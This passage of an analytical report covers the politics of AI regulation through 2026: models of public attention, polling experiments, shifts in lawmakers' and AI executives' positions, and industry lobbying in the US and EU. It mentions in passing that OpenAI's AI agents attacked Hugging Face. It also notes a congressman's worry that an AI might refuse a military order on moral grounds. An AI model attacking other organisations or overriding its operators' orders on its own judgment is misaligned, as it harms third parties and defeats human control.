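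But these polls measure people's fears rather than what they have paid or lost, and few opponents of local data centres gave utility bills as their reason. It isn't clear that even 15% of Americans had been noticeably harmed by AI, financially or otherwise, by the end of 2026.

The third condition has changed more clearly. Hundreds of AI agents attacking a real company is at least as exciting as a riot on television. But interest in the riots Downs described lasted only as long as the television pictures did, so interest in AI attacks may fade too. The second condition still holds, since AI brings large benefits to its developers, their investors and many of its users.

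His conditions also apply better to some AI problems than to others. Higher electricity bills remind people of the problem every month, but people who fear extinction get no such reminder, because nobody is harmed until it is too late for concern to help. Interest in data centres could therefore last for years while interest in losing control of AI goes through another cycle. In December 2026 the second wave was about five months old, which was too early to tell whether this would happen.

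### Competition for limited space

Downs only briefly mentions competition between issues, but *The rise and fall of social problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats it as the main mechanism. In its model, problems compete for public attention, a scarce resource, in "arenas" such as the news media. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, such as the number of pages in a newspaper or the days a legislative committee has for hearings. Problems need continuing drama to hold their place. Because the arenas are connected, success in one helps a problem in the others. For example, senators may comment on a viral post, and journalists then report their comments.

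In the competition model, a war or a recession can be enough to push a problem out of public view, even though nobody has solved it, grown tired of it or worked out what solving it would cost. The model therefore explains the environmental polls of the 1970s better than Downs's account does, since concern about the environment kept growing while the energy crisis and unemployment took over the lists of most important problems.

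Hilgartner and Bosk also rank problems in a hierarchy, according to a summary by Geels and Penna given in the blog post *Celebrity status*. A few problems reach celebrity status. A larger number get some attention, which professionals, activists and interest groups sustain. Most stay on the margins. AI risk in 2024 fits the middle level well, and a commentator who expected it to reach celebrity status could easily conclude that concern had disappeared.

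The autumn of 2026 is harder to explain by competition alone. Americans were also hearing about living costs, tariffs, military action against Iran and the midterm elections, yet warnings about AI still reached a huge audience. Hilgartner and Bosk could answer that the attack on Hugging Face made AI risk more dramatic. Similarly, scientists' warnings about global warming got little public attention until the extraordinary heat and drought of the summer of 1988. But it's easy to call an event dramatic once everyone is talking about it, which weakens this answer.

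### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

If attention is scarce, focusing on one AI risk can draw attention away from another. Critics of the extinction warnings have said since 2023 that this is happening. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat. *Nature* published an editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debate assesses risk, objects to the editorial. An essay in Noema warned that the focus on a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers. Members of the House of Lords also said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent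 cultural imposition*.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential risk, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

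Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference that large, after a correction for the many comparisons (the three studies had 69 hypotheses in total).

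| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
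| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. That is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up by one point. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, though mostly by amounts that chance could explain. Those ratings should have fallen if worry about one risk pushed out worry about another. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

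The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, the largest change in the table, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold after the correction. It didn't reappear in the larger third study. But half the people in the second study were British and nobody in the third was, so there could still be a distraction effect limited to Britain. Also, each person in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while people in the third rated them all.

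A bigger limitation is that ratings don't force people to choose between risks. Someone can give extinction and deepfakes ten out of ten each, whereas a newspaper can't put both at the top of its front page. The first two studies also asked people to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings. They measured the effect of five headlines on Prolific volunteers rather than months of coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes makes the suitably modest claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

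The limited evidence on news coverage doesn't suggest that extinction took up much space, since few articles on AI's harms mentioned it. But this evidence can't show what editors would have printed if nobody had warned of extinction. Nobody seems to have tested the claim about regulators. The critics' argument is most plausible there, because a minister who spends two days at Bletchley has two fewer days to work on issues such as facial recognition.

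### Long stability, then sudden change

Attention can come and go many times without producing a law. The political scientist John Kingdon explained this with three streams that usually develop separately: problems that people notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections and the public mood. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens briefly, and a proposal that had no chance a year earlier can pass.

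Kingdon's model is mostly about what happens to concern once it exists. In May 2023 AI had a problem stream, but the extinction statement was one sentence long and had no proposed legislation attached. If Kingdon is right, the groups that kept drafting legislation through the quiet of 2024 and 2025 will have an advantage when a policy window opens, because they will have a text ready. But under the same model, a window opened by anger about electricity bills may lead to a law on electricity bills rather than the AI law campaigners hope for.

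Baumgartner and Jones describe the same pattern over decades in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*. Most policies hardly change from year to year, because small groups of specialists run them by routine and resist disturbance (negative feedback). Occasionally a crisis or a new way of seeing the issue breaks the routine. Each change then encourages the next (positive feedback), and governments create and abolish programmes within a short time. Political scientists call this punctuated equilibrium. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* traces it to limited attention. Governments, like people, can concentrate on only a few issues at once, so they neglect most of them and then overhaul one in a hurry.

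On this model, a quiet year is weak evidence about the prospects of AI regulation, since most large changes follow a long period without any. That weakens the claim that pressure has waned, but it is no reason to expect a breakthrough. Most quiet years are followed by another quiet year, and the model does not predict when the next burst will come.

### The thermostat

In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough. He wrote the idea as

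R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy people prefer, P is the amount they have, and R is their demand for more. People rarely know P* as a number, but they can tell a pollster whether the government is doing too little, too much or about enough. Suppose that the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 100.

| Invented case | Preferred policy (P*) | Actual policy (P) | Demand for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
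| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Government passes a law | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Government repeals some rules | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| AI seems more dangerous, same rules | 75 | 40 | 35 |

In the second row, people want as much regulation as before, but demand falls by three quarters because they have mostly got it. Someone who saw only the poll would think the public had lost interest. In the third row, demand rises because the government deregulated. The fourth row has the same result, but because people have become more afraid. So when a single poll finds strong demand, you can't tell from it whether people have become more afraid or the government has become more lenient.

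Public opinion on the environment in the 1970s moved in the direction the thermostat model predicts. Governments passed strong laws and spent much more on pollution control. The share of Americans who thought the country was spending too much on the environment then grew from 7% in 1973 to 11% in 1977, and Resources for the Future noted some slackening of support for higher spending. But 47% still said the country was spending too little, so policy had not yet reached the level they wanted.

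Applied to AI, the thermostatic model reverses one step in the argument that public pressure waned. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. If the model is right, that should have increased demand for regulation, whether or not people were paying more attention to AI. In early 2026, a majority of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. That would fit the model, but we would need answers to the same question from before the order was revoked to show that demand rose.

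The thermostatic model also requires people to notice what the government does. Otherwise, new rules won't reduce demand for more. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion on the environment* argues that once Americans agreed they wanted a clean environment, they left the means to their representatives, and that most didn't know about the debate over the law on toxic waste sites. An executive order on AI is probably no better known. If so, demand for regulation would depend mostly on how dangerous AI seems, and hardly at all on the rules already in place.

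### Evidence that could separate the models

In all of these models, attention can collapse while worry stays high, so the steady American concern in Pew's surveys after 2023 doesn't favour one model over another. Why attention fell and what happened next would be better tests.

Testing Downs's explanation requires asking people the same question about costs repeatedly. If he is right, people should become less willing to accept slower product development or higher prices before they lose interest in the danger. Pollsters have repeated such a question about pollution, and willingness to accept costs rose. For AI there are only single polls, such as Quinnipiac's question about safety standards that slow development.

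Researchers could test the competition model by checking whether AI's weekly share of news stories drops when a large unrelated story breaks. The counts of AI stories for 2023 are detailed enough to start with, but nobody seems to have matched them with other news. Testing punctuated equilibrium requires a long record of legal changes, large and small, and AI law is too new to have one.

The thermostat model would be the easiest to test. A pollster could ask people in one state whether the government is doing too much or too little about AI, before and after the state passes a safety law, and do the same in a similar state that passes none. If the model is right, demand for regulation should fall only in the first state. The Annenberg question would work, but it has been asked nationally only once so far.

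A year without another attack like the one on Hugging Face would also help show whether the second wave of concern depended on dramatic events or on the costs of AI. If it depended on dramatic events, searches and coverage should drop within months, as they did in 2023. If people had started bearing the costs themselves, they would have a reason to keep paying attention.

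## How lawmakers and AI executives changed their stance

Pew found that Americans were as concerned about AI in June 2026 as in the summer of 2023. Over those three years, many lawmakers and company leaders went from asking for strict rules to warning against them, and several later asked for them again. Steady public concern can't by itself explain both changes.

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

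Few researchers surveyed people in office about AI both before and after ChatGPT came out. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares a survey of 524 American local officials in April and May 2022 with one of 504 in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16.

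The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about six times its standard error. The party samples were smaller, but even if only 150 Republicans had answered each time, their 25-point rise would be more than four times its standard error.

The second survey ran during the weeks around the extinction statement, when alarm was at its height. Two surveys can't show whether the new Republican majority for regulation lasted. The study cites ChatGPT as a likely cause of the shift but can't rule out others. Pew found a 14-point rise in public concern over roughly the same period, so officials may have followed the public, or both may have reacted to the same news. The officials surveyed ran towns and counties and had no power to license frontier models.

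### How much legislatures talked about AI

Counts of legislative activity cover more recent years than the surveys of officials. Two of these counts come from the yearly AI Index by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), in the 2025 and 2026 editions of *Policy and Governance*. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments for words related to AI and automation.

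| Measure | Source | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills in the US Congress | *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* | 88 (2022), 181 (2023) |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | Stanford HAI | 18 (2022), 131 (2023), 102 (2025) |
| Mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries | Stanford HAI | 1,557 (2023), 1,889 (2024) |
| Share of speeches in 33 parliaments that touch on AI | Chueri and Törnberg | 1.06% (2023), 1.70% (January to April 2026) |

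Legislators outside the US Congress talked about AI more in 2024 than in 2023. In Congress, the number of witnesses at AI hearings fell by at least a fifth in 2024, then rose again to 102 in 2025. The columnists who wrote in 2024 that Washington had lost interest were right about hearings, although members of Congress spend less time in Washington in an election year anyway.

None of these counts separates alarm about AI from enthusiasm for it. In the 33 parliaments, the share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Combined with the figures in the table, this means speeches about work account for about 60% of the total increase. Of the responses speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2% were about investing in AI or helping firms adopt it, 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it, and most of the rest were about training. American speakers were among the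 most optimistic.

Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, even after accounting for ideology, country and year. Their data cover only debates in lower houses, so they exclude the Senate hearings where much of the American argument took place. We can also learn little about a party's view of safety tests from a debate about jobs. But the data do show that attention to AI in a parliament can grow by more than half while most proposals are for more AI.

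Industry's share of congressional witnesses also rose, from 27% in the Congress of 2023–24 to 37% in the next one, while universities' share fell from 25% to 15%, according to Stanford HAI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 called "Oversight of AI" and found that their 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. She argues that witnesses used stories about progress to make some kinds of regulation look unworkable or even anti-American. If she is right, the industry already strongly influenced the debate when senators sounded most worried.

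### From licences to the race with China

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at the first of those hearings on 16 May 2023. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. On 8 May 2025, he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a heavy-handed European system of approval before release would be, and Altman called it "disastrous". He also wanted as much of the world as possible to adopt American AI technology, from chips to software, according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*.

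Observers with opposite politics noticed the change in the Senate. The free-market R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) described the 2023 debate as much more "fear-based" and the race with China as the dominant concern of 2025. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported with dismay that Cruz's hearing included almost no mention of catastrophic risk and none of existential risk.

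Part of the contrast comes from the setting. The first hearing was about rules and the second about competition, and Republicans had taken control of the Senate in between. Cruz also asked about a broad system of approval, while Altman's licences would have covered only the most capable models. Still, a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman didn't defend his earlier proposal when Cruz asked.

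The Senate began to change earlier, in September 2023, when Chuck Schumer gathered technology executives and others for the first of a series of closed-door "Insight Forums". He hoped to pass a bipartisan law within a year that would encourage AI and reduce its biggest risks, according to the Associated Press' *Tech titans give senators advice on AI in a closed-door forum*. Schumer said afterwards that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI.

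The forums led to the roadmap of May 2024, which urged Congress to raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year and left most of the legislating to committees. It had a section on guarding against AI's risks but didn't propose a licensing agency. Within eight months, Schumer's group had shifted its focus from writing a law to funding research, while Joe Biden was still president and Democrats still controlled the Senate.

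### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The names of the international summits changed in a similar way, dropping the word "safety". The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The names are weak evidence of a change in stance, because each host chooses one that suits its own interests.

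Safety was still on the agenda at the Seoul summit, held the same month that Tyler Cowen declared the safety movement dead. Critics complained about the poor attendance, but eight countries and the European Union pledged there to set up their own AI safety institutes, Stanford HAI reports.

The shift was clearer at the Paris summit, where the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and warned other governments that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

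The United States and Britain then declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI that 60 countries had endorsed. Britain's refusal is harder to interpret than the American one, because the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not address national security enough. It was therefore objecting at least partly to a weak text rather than to rules in general.

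### Which explanation fits the dates

One proposed reason for the turn away from regulation is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, but a dispute inside one company can't explain why the vice president or a Senate committee stopped talking about catastrophe. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within a week under a mostly new board. The crisis may have made OpenAI less cautious, and it came shortly before the mood changed.

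Competition with China was already prominent in the Senate's roadmap in May 2024, so it could have contributed from the beginning. But politicians use it to support very different policies. ArcaMax reported that Representative Andy Barr thought the United States was close to losing the AI race because China was building coal-fired power plants. In Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026), Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepted that the competition was real but said the story of a race was "used to unlock" other policies, such as preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws.

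Some people even used the AI race to argue for more caution. In written testimony to a House committee in June 2025, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official on AI policy, described a commercial and military race with China and a second race, towards superintelligence, of "humanity against time and our own creation" (Beall, 2025). Someone who believes both races are happening could want fewer rules for ordinary products and more for the most advanced models. Rivalry with China also began before 2024, so it doesn't explain the change in stance on its own.

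The change of US administration could explain the sharpest part of the shift. President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Vance spoke in Paris three weeks later, and Altman testified in May. An executive has little to gain from proposing a licensing agency to a government that dislikes regulation. But the change of administration can't explain the roadmap, which came out eight months before Trump returned to office.

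Commercial stakes also only partly explain why AI executives changed their stance. AI companies had more to lose from strict rules as they grew, which could explain why executives' support for regulation gradually weakened from 2023 to 2025. But the companies were far larger in September 2026, when OpenAI asked for mandatory rules. Its managers may have decided by then that public distrust would hurt the company more than regulation would, or that one national law would be cheaper to comply with than many state laws.

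The remaining explanation is that the feared catastrophes hadn't happened. This fits the quiet of 2024 and 2025. If it is right, we would also expect alarm to return after a serious incident, as it did in the summer of 2026. Two years without a disaster was a poor argument against the warnings of 2023, because most of them were about future systems. But politicians may well have found it persuasive, since a busy committee can always put off dealing with a harm that hasn't occurred.

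The dates suggest that the shift had several causes, though they don't show what any particular politician was thinking. The Senate had started to move towards research funding and competition before the 2024 election, Trump's return made the shift much sharper, and the lack of a disaster made it easy to sustain.

### Alarm in Congress before the attack

Some lawmakers grew more worried while the official message was still about winning the AI race. At the hearing where Beall testified, the Democrat Jill Tokuda asked whether any country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. The Republican Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*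 quotes Johnson calling safety and speed "conflicting values" and asking whether more safety would make America lose the race.

These members were a small minority. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 blog post, found roughly 20 members of Congress, out of 535, who took artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. AGI means AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members.

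The count is informal. The author had one language model search for each member's public statements and another score them, and warned that the results were subjective and noisy. Members who worried only in private would also have scored low. But even if the true number was three times as high, most of Congress had not publicly engaged with the subject six months before the attack on Hugging Face.

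The 20 didn't all want the same thing either. Bernie Sanders and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were concerned about safety, while the Republican Rick Crawford worried about losing the AI race and didn't discuss extinction. In a Senate speech on 25 February 2026, Sanders described AI and robotics as part of the most profound technological revolution in history (Congressional Record, 2026).

In April, members of a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI's potential but ended up voicing their fears, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Dave Min's website. Not all of these fears were about human survival. One member asked about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, and another asked about fake pornographic images. John McGuire, a Republican, worried that an AI system might refuse a military order on moral grounds,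 which is almost the opposite of what most safety campaigners fear.

### The executives turn back

Employees of frontier AI companies called for tools to slow development in their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but the heads of their companies took longer to call for action. On 9 September, OpenAI urged congressional offices to act, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would lobby for mandatory national safety requirements. He also supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".

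Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

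Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He said Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also didn't sign the 2023 extinction statement, so his position seems to have moved less than Altman's.

Executives changed what they asked of Congress more than what they said about the danger. Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". In 2025, when Washington was talking mostly about China, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) includes both statements. Amodei was still worried, even though executives' requests to Congress alone would have suggested that they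 had stopped worrying.

Their new demands are also hard to take at face value. The agreement they signed with Trump in late September was voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. Altman had asked for regulation before and then argued against a form of it. OpenAI's support for a specific bill that would delay one of its own models would be better evidence that it wants regulation.

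Trump did not join the reversal. In late September he promised never to "stifle" AI, and after the midterms he said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", as MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports. Congress was slow to act. With the Senate about to leave for the campaign, the only step it could plausibly take was a fairly weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

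### What Democrats promised after the midterms

Democratic leaders sounded very different in November 2026 from a year earlier. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, avoided taking a position on a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI, saying the issue hadn't reached the leadership yet. A poll for the campaign group Demand Progress had found that 56% of Democratic voters wanted him and Chuck Schumer to block the plan, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Days after that comment, Jeffries set up a commission on AI that would work "in partnership with the innovation community". Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *Hakeem Jeffries Pilloried for Putting Pro-Industry Democrats on AI Policy Task Force* (2025) called it far too close to the industry.

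After Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Schumer's spokeswoman promised comprehensive legislation on AI's serious risks to security, workers and consumers. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted a pause on advanced AI development at the top of the agenda, and the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus agreed. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed proposed an independent agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which is close to what OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested in 2023.

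The obstacles to regulation were partly within Congress. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI because Congress had made too little progress since Schumer's working group met in 2023. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* quotes him as saying, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything." Lau and colleagues write that Jeffries had declined to rule out a similar panel in the House, but that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. According to Business Today's *Tough regulations ahead*, Schumer told an audience in Washington that his priorities would include protecting consumers from higher energy costs. That priority wouldn't require any rules for AI models.

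Cruz changed his tone more than most Democrats did. In May 2025 he said the choice was between entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control policies". In November 2026 he told reporters he hoped both parties could find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk", although he thought a separate committee made no sense. By then, more than two dozen House members, including some Republicans, had formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

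### Did elites lead the public or follow it?

By the spring of 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, public concern, officials' support for regulation and warnings from executives had all grown. No survey is frequent enough to show which grew first.

Concern about AI stayed level in Pew's survey in 2025, even though the vice president and the head of OpenAI were both arguing against strict rules. It should have fallen if Americans took their worries mainly from politicians and executives. Concern fell among people aged 50 to 64 but rose among adults under 30, though both groups heard the same leaders. So leaders did not draw the public away from its concern, and they didn't follow the public either, since federal policy moved towards deregulation while most Americans stayed more concerned than excited.

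The order of events in 2026 suggests that Democratic leaders followed public opinion. Americans turned against data centres in February and March, and the leadership made its promises after an election in which candidates across the country had campaigned on the issue. Jeffries' caution in December 2025 makes it hard to argue that he had been leading voters. Sanders is an exception, because he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres early in the year.

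The executives were probably responding to people and events closer to them. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, over a thousand AI workers had asked for a slower pace, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's essay appeared. Cruz is a poor example of a politician responding to voters, since he won re-election in 2024 and does not face them again until 2030. He may simply have found the summer's events alarming.

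Hickenlooper, by contrast, was open about the electoral reason. He wrote to the candidates for Senate leader that, with the presidential election two years away, the party had "a two-year audition" on affordability, accountability and AI safety.

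## Lobbying and election money

Most Americans told pollsters that they wanted stricter AI rules, yet by early 2026 Congress had passed almost none. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, blame a surge of corporate lobbyists that has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Critics of the safety movement say instead that rich donors paid for the alarm about AI. Both groups did spend money, but a list of payments isn't enough to show what effect it had.

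### Why blocking a law is easier than passing one

A US federal law has to pass both chambers of Congress, usually with 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and then avoid a presidential veto. Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one stage. If a bill has five stages left and an 80% chance of passing each, its chance of becoming law is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Supporters who make one stage certain raise that to 41%, while opponents who cut one stage from 80% to 20% lower it to 8%. These figures treat the stages as independent, which real stages aren't.

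Low salience makes their job cheaper, because a legislator who quietly lets a popular bill die in committee will lose few votes over it.

Scholars call this kind of influence regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defines it broadly, following the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. It also cites Thomas Metcalf, who argues that AI is prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

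Under this broad definition, capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because frontier companies could come to dominate it, even without corruption, and because lawyers, hospitals or universities could use it to protect themselves from competition by AI. The presence or absence of a strong AI law therefore doesn't prove whether the public or lobbyists won.

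### How an industry blocks a popular rule

AI lobbying often begins with teaching lawmakers about the technology. Craig Albright is the top lobbyist for The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. He called educating members of Congress "the primary thing that we do" in *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a 2024 Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Lobbyists build trust when they give a briefing without asking for anything, so a congressional aide is likely to call them later to ask whether a proposed safety test is practical. University researchers could give a second opinion, but they told the reporters that they lacked the computing power to keep up with the companies. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who specialises in AI, said the constant theme of the lobbyists' lessons was "don't do what the EU has done".

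Lobbyists and technology executives also have direct access to the people who decide policy. On 10 December 2025 the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman sat with President Trump, the commerce secretary and technology executives at a televised White House meeting. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that the guests successfully pressed for steps to secure American dominance, including more exports of AI chips. Trump signed an order against state AI laws the next day. One day is too short for the meeting to have produced the order, but the guests met Trump while the White House was finishing it.

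Lobbyists can also try to influence a law's definitions, which few voters follow, so that a company's product falls outside a regulated category and needs no exemption. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*, OpenAI repeatedly told European officials in 2022 that the EU's planned AI Act shouldn't treat its general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with strict duties on transparency and traceability.

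Reframing an issue changes what a vote on it seems to be about. Tanglis and O'Grady report that in November 2025, technology, energy and investment companies announced the AI Infrastructure Coalition, which promised to "fortify our nation's security in the AI race against China". Neighbours can win an argument about a proposed data centre's water use and noise, but objecting looks unpatriotic if the building is part of a race with China. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) predicted that companies would go from defence to offence as Congress turned from punishing social media platforms to winning the global technology race. A year later, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) found that national security and infrastructure had become more prominent than the older disputes over content and privacy.

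If one level of government is hostile, an industry can try to move the decision to another. The central demand of the AI industry's political groups is a single national framework to replace state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The companies argue that fifty sets of rules would slow them down and help China. That may be true, but Congress could also override the states without passing strict rules of its own. Federal preemption was a dominant lobbying subject in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

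The last method is to threaten legislators' seats. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), spent about $8 million in 2026 to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written his state's AI safety law. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish opponents and reward friends in both parties. Such a threat works best on politicians who drop a bill to avoid becoming a target.

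### The European talks of 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, has documented the fullest example of several of these methods used at once, the lobbying over the EU's AI Act. Its report *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) says that companies lobbied during the first drafting of the Act for the right to assess their own high-risk systems. In June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used official documents to reveal that OpenAI had lobbied over definitions and tried to weaken the law while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. Some of OpenAI's proposed amendments appeared in the version that the European Parliament approved that month.

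OpenAI answered that policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022 and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*. ChatGPT had not been released at that point, so OpenAI was not resisting widespread public alarm. Few people outside Brussels had heard of the draft law.

In 2023 the European Parliament decided to regulate foundation models, the large models on which other companies build applications. The big technology companies then turned their lobbying to the European Commission and national governments, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023). Industry took part in 66% of the meetings on AI that members of the Parliament held that year, up from 56% in 2019–22, and in 86% of those held by high-level Commission officials. France, Germany and Italy then blocked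 rules for the developers of foundation models, a turnaround that Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes to intense lobbying.

Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that by 27 November the law was "faltering in the home stretch". On the same day, a group of technology trade associations published a statement, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), that objected to the "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions" in the proposals for general-purpose AI.

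The order of events supports the Observatory's account, since the companies moved their lobbying elsewhere soon after they started losing in the Parliament. The meeting counts are weaker evidence because they don't show what anyone said, and officials writing rules for an industry would meet with it often even if they ignored its advice. The French government also had its own reason to resist, because the young French company Mistral AI was building such models. Mistral had opened a lobbying office that summer, so it is hard to separate what the company wanted from what the government wanted for it.

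Despite the companies' lobbying, the Act that emerged from a 36-hour negotiation in December included obligations for providers of general-purpose models, though Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says the industry had weakened them. Lobbying then shifted to the code of practice on how those providers should comply. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that campaigners found big technology companies also had "structural advantages" in that process.

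Safety campaigners had also lobbied. According to Weiss-Blatt in Techdirt, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute successfully pushed the EU to cover general-purpose systems in the first place. The final text was a compromise between the two campaigns, neither of which visibly relied much on opinion polls.

### What American disclosures count

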